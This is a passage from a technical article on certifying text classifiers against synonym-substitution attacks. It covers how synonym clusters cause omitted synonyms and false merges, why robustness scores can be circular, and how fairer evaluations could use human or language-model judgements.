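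Huang and colleagues tested AdaptDel with RoBERTa on film reviews, Yelp reviews, spam and unreliable news. Compared with earlier methods, it increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50% and lowered standard accuracy by at most two points. The median number of texts that a certificate covers rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a few million, so for a text of 200 words, 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only about five more edits.

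An average IMDB review has 97 replaceable words, so a certificate for six or even 26 edits doesn't cover an attacker who may swap all of them. An encoder's guarantee holds for any number of swaps within clusters, but it doesn't apply if the attacker inserts even one word.

### Encoding first and certifying the rest

A developer can combine the two approaches by encoding the text and then certifying the classifier against the changes that remain after encoding. For each position, the developer lists the representatives that the attacker can reach. If a certificate covers every combination of these representatives, it also covers every allowed variant of the original text, because each variant is encoded as one of those combinations. None of the studies above tests the two approaches together, but the effect on each certificate follows from the formulas.

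With IBP, a word becomes a point if all its swaps stay within its cluster, so only the exposed words need boxes. The same applies during training, which might reduce the loss of standard accuracy. With growth bounds, an in-cluster swap makes every δⱼ zero, so it adds nothing to the possible change in the output.

With SAFER, only the exposed words contribute to Q. Suppose a review has 100 replaceable words, each with an overlap of 99%, and the clusters fully cover 90 of them. If the other ten keep the same overlap, Q falls from 0.63 to 0.10. The correct label then needs a measured lead of about 0.24, whereas no lead was large enough without the clusters.

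To benefit from the clusters, a developer must encode the text first and then choose SAFER's random replacements based on the representatives. If the developer instead left SAFER unchanged and used an encoder with its classifier as the model that votes, the certificate would still be valid, but SAFER would calculate the overlaps from the original words and count in-cluster swaps as changes.

If AdaptDel deleted whole words, it would count edits in the encoded text. A certificate for six edits would cover six arbitrary insertions, deletions or replacements, and any number of synonym swaps within clusters elsewhere in the text.

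The combination also allows smaller clusters, because the certificate can cover swaps such as "good" for "fair", where merging the two words would reduce accuracy too much. Certified accuracy still can't exceed the classifier's standard accuracy on encoded text, so merging that lowers standard accuracy also lowers the maximum possible certified accuracy.

Certificates are most useful for texts with too many reachable encodings to check one by one. IBP calculates bounds only once per text, however many encodings there are.

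## How the definition of clusters decides what is guaranteed

Encoders, IBP and SAFER all give guarantees about a list of allowed swaps that somebody has to choose. If the list is wrong, the proof still holds, but it covers the wrong swaps. Mistakes are especially serious for an encoder, because it applies its table to every text before classification.

### Omitted synonyms and false merges

A cluster can leave out a real synonym. Suppose "riveting" and "gripping" are in different clusters. An attacker can then change "a riveting film" to "a gripping film". The two phrases mean the same thing but have different encodings, so the classifier may label them differently.

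A cluster can also include a word with a different meaning, an error called a false merge. TextFooler, which takes its synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in one film review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". If a developer put "riveting" and "baffling" in one cluster, "a riveting film" and "a baffling film" would have the same encoding. If the correct labels differ, the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them, however it was trained.

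Merging clusters repairs omissions without creating new ones, because synonyms that were in separate clusters now share one. But it also adds false merges and never removes any. Merging a cluster of *a* words with one of *b* words makes *a* × *b* new pairs indistinguishable. If a developer merges two clusters of five words to cover one missing pair of synonyms, the encoder also stops distinguishing 24 other pairs.

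The class of 19,122 words that Jia and colleagues found contains about 183 million pairs. Each word had at most eight neighbours, so the attacker could directly swap at most 153,000 of these pairs. Putting the whole class in one cluster would therefore merge more than a thousand times as many pairs as the attacker could directly swap.

### Why synonyms don't fall into separate groups

Dividing words into clusters treats synonymy as all or nothing, but similarity of meaning is a matter of degree. In *Cross Comparison of Synonym Graphs in A Multi Linguistic Context*, Strori, Bombaci and Bingol (2007) start from a strict definition, which they attribute to Leibniz, that swapping two synonyms never changes whether a sentence is true. They note that such pairs are very rare, if they exist at all, and that in practice two words are synonyms only in a particular context. A developer must therefore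 choose how close in meaning two words have to be. Whatever the limit, a chain of words that each fall within it can still connect two words that don't, as the chain from "great" to "mediocre" does.

When lists of nearest neighbours have a maximum length, one word can be on another's list without the reverse being true. People also disagree about the best replacements for a word. In the survey reported in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, participants chose suggestions from the CONCAT method most often, but no method had a clear majority, which suggests that these preferences are highly subjective.

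Words with several senses cause a different problem. WordNet groups words into synonym sets, each for one meaning, so "board" is in one set with "plank" and in another with "committee". An encoder that looks up only the spelling can't distinguish these senses. Each swap is correct in its own context, but to cover both, the encoder has to put "plank" and "committee" in the same cluster.

"Recommend" shows the same difficulty with words that matter more to a classifier. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee, 2022, revised 2023) gives two of the word's WordNet senses. In "I highly recommend it", the word expresses a good opinion, and its only synonym is "commend". When a travel agent recommends not travelling, the word means to push for something, and its synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". The table shows what happens when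 a developer puts these four words into fixed clusters.

| Clusters | Omitted synonym pairs | False merges |
|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | recommend–commend, recommend–urge, recommend–advocate, urge–advocate | none |
| {recommend, commend}, {urge, advocate} | recommend–urge, recommend–advocate | none |
| {recommend, urge, advocate}, {commend} | recommend–commend | none |
| {recommend, commend, urge, advocate} | none | commend–urge, commend–advocate |

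Every row has errors. With the single cluster, "the paper commended the minister's resignation" and "the paper urged the minister's resignation" become identical, although the minister has already resigned in the first and the paper is calling for the resignation in the second.

The problem is worse than the table shows, because two words count as synonyms there if they match in any sense. "The teacher commended the student" and "the teacher recommended the student" mean different things, so even a cluster of these two words causes a false merge in some sentences. The encoder would have to use context to avoid this, which would make the guarantee much harder to keep.

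### How far the chains reach

WordNet's synonym sets are small, averaging fewer than two words according to *Polish and English wordnets* (2014), a statistical comparison of the two databases. But words with many senses belong to many sets and link those sets together.

Strori and colleagues built a graph of the 125,207 English words in WordNet 2.0, linking every two words that share a synonym set in any sense. The largest connected component had 26,095 words, about a fifth of the vocabulary, and all the others were very small by comparison. An encoder that covered every swap in this graph would have to replace all 26,095 words with the same representative.

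"Break" had the most synonyms, with 98. The most central word, "get", was on average 4.84 steps from the other words in the component, so a route through "get" connects two typical members in about ten steps. The two words furthest apart were "elating" and "well timed", at 30 steps. *Global Organization of the Lexicon*, a study of WordNet's nouns, also found that words with several meanings shorten the distances between words across the network.

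Jia and colleagues' largest component contained an even larger share of the vocabulary, 38%. Chains form in the counter-fitted graph whenever words' vectors lie close enough together, and in the WordNet graph when words belong to more than one synonym set.

Small components can mean that the synonym list is incomplete. The Turkish WordNet that Strori and colleagues studied had 15,491 words, and its largest component contained only 420 of them, or 2.7%. It had about 1.2 links per word, compared with 2.2 in the English WordNet. A developer could cover all the swaps in such a graph with fairly small clusters, but an attacker who speaks Turkish would know many synonyms that the graph lacks.

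### How many swaps use real synonyms

Chiang and Lee checked how often attacks replace words with synonyms that fit the context. They used 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT model trained on AG's News. PWWS took its synonyms from WordNet here, rather than from counter-fitted vectors as in the SEM experiments. Software determined the sense of each of the 26,600 replaced words and checked whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense.

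Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense in context. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the original word in some other sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense. For example, PWWS changed "around the world" to "around the cosmos", and "blood" became "lineage" in a sentence about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood.

The exact percentages are uncertain because software often misidentifies word senses. A table in the same paper's appendix gives 16.2% and 73.2% for BERT, out of the same 26,600 words. But the overall pattern is consistent across a CNN, an LSTM and RoBERTa, with between 15.7% and 16.8% of the replacements matching the sense and between 70% and 75% having the wrong one.

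To protect a classifier against every PWWS swap, an encoder has to merge all the pairs that PWWS uses. Because the PWWS synonym list is loose, some of these merges are false, such as "world" with "cosmos" and "blood" with "lineage".

Chiang and Lee also took words that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News articles and looked up 30 candidate replacements for each, either from counter-fitted vectors or from BERT. They used BERT both with the original word hidden and with it visible. The table gives the average number of candidates of each type.

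| Source of candidates | Synonym in the right sense | Synonym in another sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitted vectors did best, but they found a synonym in the right sense for at most about one word in five. For "team", they produced "squad" and "group", but also "computer", "appliance" and "chore". For "sets", in a headline about a team setting a launch date, they produced "defines" and "establishes", but also "gambling" and "toys".

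A stricter distance limit would remove some of these words but not the synonyms with the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee tested how well the similarity of two word vectors separates right-sense synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Similarity scored 0.980 for antonyms and at least 0.900 for random words, but only 0.627 for synonyms in another sense, as expected, since a word has one vector for all its meanings. Other forms of the same word scored 0.433 because they tend to be closer to the original than its right-sense synonyms are. Tightening the limit therefore keeps "recommends" with "recommend" but drops "commend".

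### What readers make of the swaps

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether attacks had preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They required an average of at least 4 for the meaning to count as preserved. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's averaged 2.70.

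They then made TextFooler stricter by adding a grammar checker and using further ratings to set minimum similarities for the swapped words and for the sentences around them. The next table shows the effect on attacks against BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning preserved, original | Meaning preserved, stricter | Attack success, original | Attack success, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
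| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity mattered most. Removing it raised the success rate on IMDB from 13.9% to 87.1%. Removing the limit on sentence similarity raised the rate to 45.0%, and removing the grammar checker raised it to only 15.0%.

This weakens the case for synonym encoders. The stricter attack rarely succeeded in these tests, even though BERT had no defence. Much of a defence's improvement against the original attacks may come from ignoring swaps that change the meaning. But the stricter attack also excludes many real synonyms, as the similarity scores for "recommend" and related words suggest, so its low success rate doesn't prove that BERT is robust to all of them.

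Real attackers may not need perfect synonyms. A spammer can accept an awkward sentence if the reader still understands the offer. Morris and colleagues agree that some situations call for looser rules, such as when people download an illegal copy of a document and don't mind the changes made to it. A developer who wants to cover such attacks has to group words that a careful writer would never treat as synonyms.

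### Replies to these findings

WordNet is a narrow standard. For "recommend" in the sense of praise, it lists only "commend" as a synonym, so Chiang and Lee's method would reject "endorse", even though many reviewers could use it instead. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that WordNet has some errors and that they didn't ask people to judge the candidates outside their categories. But they consider a WordNet listing a minimum requirement, and point out that even a listed synonym in the right sense may not fit the sentence.

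The result also depends on how WordNet divides senses. WordNet lists 57 senses of "run", while OpenGloss, a newer dictionary generated by a language model, lists six. If a dictionary combines related senses, some swaps that Chiang and Lee counted as wrong would count as right. This could reduce the 75.4%, but it wouldn't make "lineage" a good replacement for "blood" in a news story about a poisoning.

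Wang and colleagues also used shorter neighbour lists for SEM than the ones Chiang and Lee examined, with at most ten neighbours and a distance limit, so the figure of 27.22 unsuitable words out of 30 doesn't apply to SEM's clusters. But on average only 2.78 of the 30 neighbours fell into any of the listed categories, so even if all of those were among the nearest ten, at least seven of the ten would be outside every category. The distance limit removes some of these, but SEM's clusters can also grow beyond ten words because representatives pass along chains of neighbours.

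How strict the distance limit is depends on what the number 0.5 means. If all word vectors have length one, the straight-line distance *d* between two of them satisfies

*d*² = 2(1 − cosine).

A distance of 0.5 then corresponds to a cosine of 0.875, slightly looser than the minimum of 0.9 that Morris and colleagues chose from their human ratings. But Morris and colleagues give the genetic algorithm's limit as a cosine of 0.75, while Alzantot and colleagues give it as a distance of 0.5. The two figures agree only if 0.5 is the *squared* distance, and Chiang and Lee also describe it as a squared error. Wang and colleagues define SEM's limit as an ordinary straight-line distance. If their software used the squared distance instead, SEM's clusters would include many more doubtful synonyms than they would under the paper's definition.

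The strongest evidence in favour of the attacks comes from Alzantot and colleagues, whose volunteers gave altered reviews their original label in 92.3% of answers. The volunteers also rated how similar the original and altered reviews were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. Morris and colleagues tested the same genetic algorithm on the same kind of film reviews and found that people didn't think it preserved the meaning.

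These results are compatible because the questions were different. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative. Morris and colleagues also argue that people may call two texts similar just because most of the words are the same. For a developer who only wants to sort reviews into positive and negative, a false merge that never changes a label does no harm.

In other tasks, replacing words with supposed synonyms is more likely to change the correct label. *AdvExpander* (2020) compares its attack, which adds text, with TextFooler, which replaces words. On the question-matching task QQP, people gave the original label to only 71.5% of TextFooler's examples. The paper attributes this mostly to poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

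An attack can preserve meaning even less often when it must defeat a stronger classifier. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that removes words or replaces them with a language model's suggestions. Human judges found that 7% of its texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Nearly all of these texts targeted a RoBERTa model that had already received adversarial training. The attack doesn't specifically look for synonyms, so these figures don't apply directly to PWWS or TextFooler, but they show that a success rate can be misleading when nobody checks whether the texts kept their meaning.

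### When a robustness score is circular

Suppose a developer divides the dictionary into random clusters of ten words, and an evaluator attacks the classifier by swapping words within those clusters. By the invariance proof, no attack can succeed, so accuracy under attack equals standard accuracy, just as it would with perfect clusters. Standard accuracy would probably be poor with random clusters, but the evaluator can't tell from the lack of a drop under attack whether the clusters contain synonyms.

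The SEM experiments are partly circular in this way. Wang and colleagues took the synonyms for the encoder and for all the attacks from the same counter-fitted vectors. They describe this as a way to compare the defences fairly, and it does give each defence the same kind of opponent. The circularity is only partial because SEM's clusters leave out some of the attacker's swaps. But if the vectors place two real synonyms far apart, neither the encoder nor the attacker treats them as synonyms, so the test can't detect the omission.

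Shared synonym lists can also make false merges look like a benefit. Suppose an undefended classifier labels 100 reviews correctly, and an attack then changes 30 of its answers. People read the altered reviews and find that 20 of those 30 now have a different sentiment, while the other 80 reviews keep their original one, so the classifier is wrong about only 10. An encoder whose clusters cover every swap keeps all 100 original labels, so it looks perfect when scored against them but is wrong about 20 reviews.

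| | Usual accuracy under attack | Accuracy according to readers |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70% | 90% |
| Encoder that covers every swap | 100% | 80% |

The encoder scores 30 points higher on the usual measure, although it makes twice as many mistakes on the altered reviews. These numbers are invented, but the same scoring error can occur in any test that counts the original label as correct after every swap.

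### A fairer test

A fair test needs to look for omitted synonyms and false merges separately, because each requires a different sample:

1. **Coverage.** Choose words at random from real texts. Collect replacements from a source that the developer did not use to build the clusters, and have people confirm that each one preserves the meaning in its sentence. Coverage is the share of these replacements that are in the original word's cluster.
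2. **False merges.** Take the same texts and replace words with other members of their clusters. Have people judge whether the meaning changed, and whether the correct label changed. The false-merge rate is the share of swaps for which it did.
3. **Robust accuracy.** Attack the complete system with the confirmed replacements from the first step, using a search that knows the cluster table. If a text has few enough reachable encodings, check them all.

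The second step has to start from the defender's clusters, because false merges occur there. The first step can't start from those clusters, or coverage will always be 100%. Evaluators should report both rates together, because a developer can improve either one by making the other worse. For example, a developer could get perfect coverage by putting every word in one cluster, or avoid all false merges by leaving every word in its own cluster.

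Published work offers several independent sources of synonyms. An evaluator could use WordNet and select the right sense of each word, as Chiang and Lee recommend. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) finds substitutes by comparing sememes, which are basic units of meaning. People can also write the replacements. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compares human swaps with those from several attack algorithms. The human swaps succeeded in 48.8% of cases and the genetic algorithm's in 38.2%, so human-written replacements can be a demanding test.

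In that comparison, people who hadn't written any of the swaps also rated each text's sentiment and naturalness from 1 to 5. A change in the average sentiment rating shows how much a swap altered the opinion, even if it didn't reverse the label. The 2019 paper on sememes used a simpler check, in which three people labelled each text and the majority decided. Morris and colleagues' question about meaning is stricter than either check, and an evaluator could ask it along with a question about the label.

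Automatic similarity scores aren't good enough to replace these judgements. Chiang and Lee tested a widely used program that compares sentences as vectors. When they replaced up to ten words in a sentence with random common words, the score mostly stayed above 0.80, and many attacks use a minimum score of about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with their antonyms gave almost the same scores as replacing them with synonyms.

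### Synonym sets from language models

Language models can now cheaply produce synonyms for each sense of a word. *OpenGloss* (Bommarito, 2025) describes an English dictionary that OpenAI's GPT-5-nano generated in under 96 hours for less than $1,000. The dictionary has about 537,000 senses for 150,000 words and expressions, with an average of three synonyms per sense.

To check the quality, Bommarito had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, review 1,000 random entries, and it flagged problems with the synonyms in 29.4% of them. After looking at some of the flagged entries, Bommarito concluded that some had real errors and others had been judged too strictly, and that human experts would need to separate the two. One kind of error appears in the entry for "photosynthesis", which gives "biological process" as a synonym even though digestion is a biological process too.

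Even a perfect dictionary of this kind wouldn't provide ready-made clusters. OpenGloss lists "procedure" and "method" as synonyms for one sense of "algorithm", and "rule" and "formula" for another, so an encoder that covered both senses would merge "method" with "formula". More than 90% of the entries have at least two senses. With about 11 synonym links per entry, chains of synonyms would probably reach further than they do in WordNet.

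Other recent projects use language models to find synonyms that fit a particular sentence. *Conceptizer* (2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to suggest replacements for a marked word. It prompts them for a wide range of candidates, including loose synonyms, because a third model, gpt-oss-120B, later removes the unsuitable ones. The broad search reduces omissions, and the filter reduces false synonyms.

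*New Evaluation Paradigm for Lexical Simplification* (2025) describes a dataset of simpler replacements for difficult words, which people compiled with suggestions from a large language model. The developers accepted a suggestion only if the model's predictions were consistent with one another. A new annotator then judged 779 of 828 replacements (94%) to be correct. Two more people independently wrote replacements for the same sentences, which can be used to look for words the dataset missed.

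Lists like these are better suited to testing an encoder than to building one, because they can give "recommend" different synonyms in a film review and in travel advice, while a fixed table puts the word in the same cluster for both. An evaluator could use the lists to measure coverage on thousands of sentences, far more than people could annotate with replacements by hand.

Language models can also help judge whether a swap preserves meaning. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares a model's judgements with those of two people on 150 examples. Agreement was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is good enough to screen many swaps, but not to measure a false-merge rate of a few percent without human checks. The judge should also be a different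 model from the one that proposed the clusters, because a model may approve its own false synonyms, which would make the test circular again.
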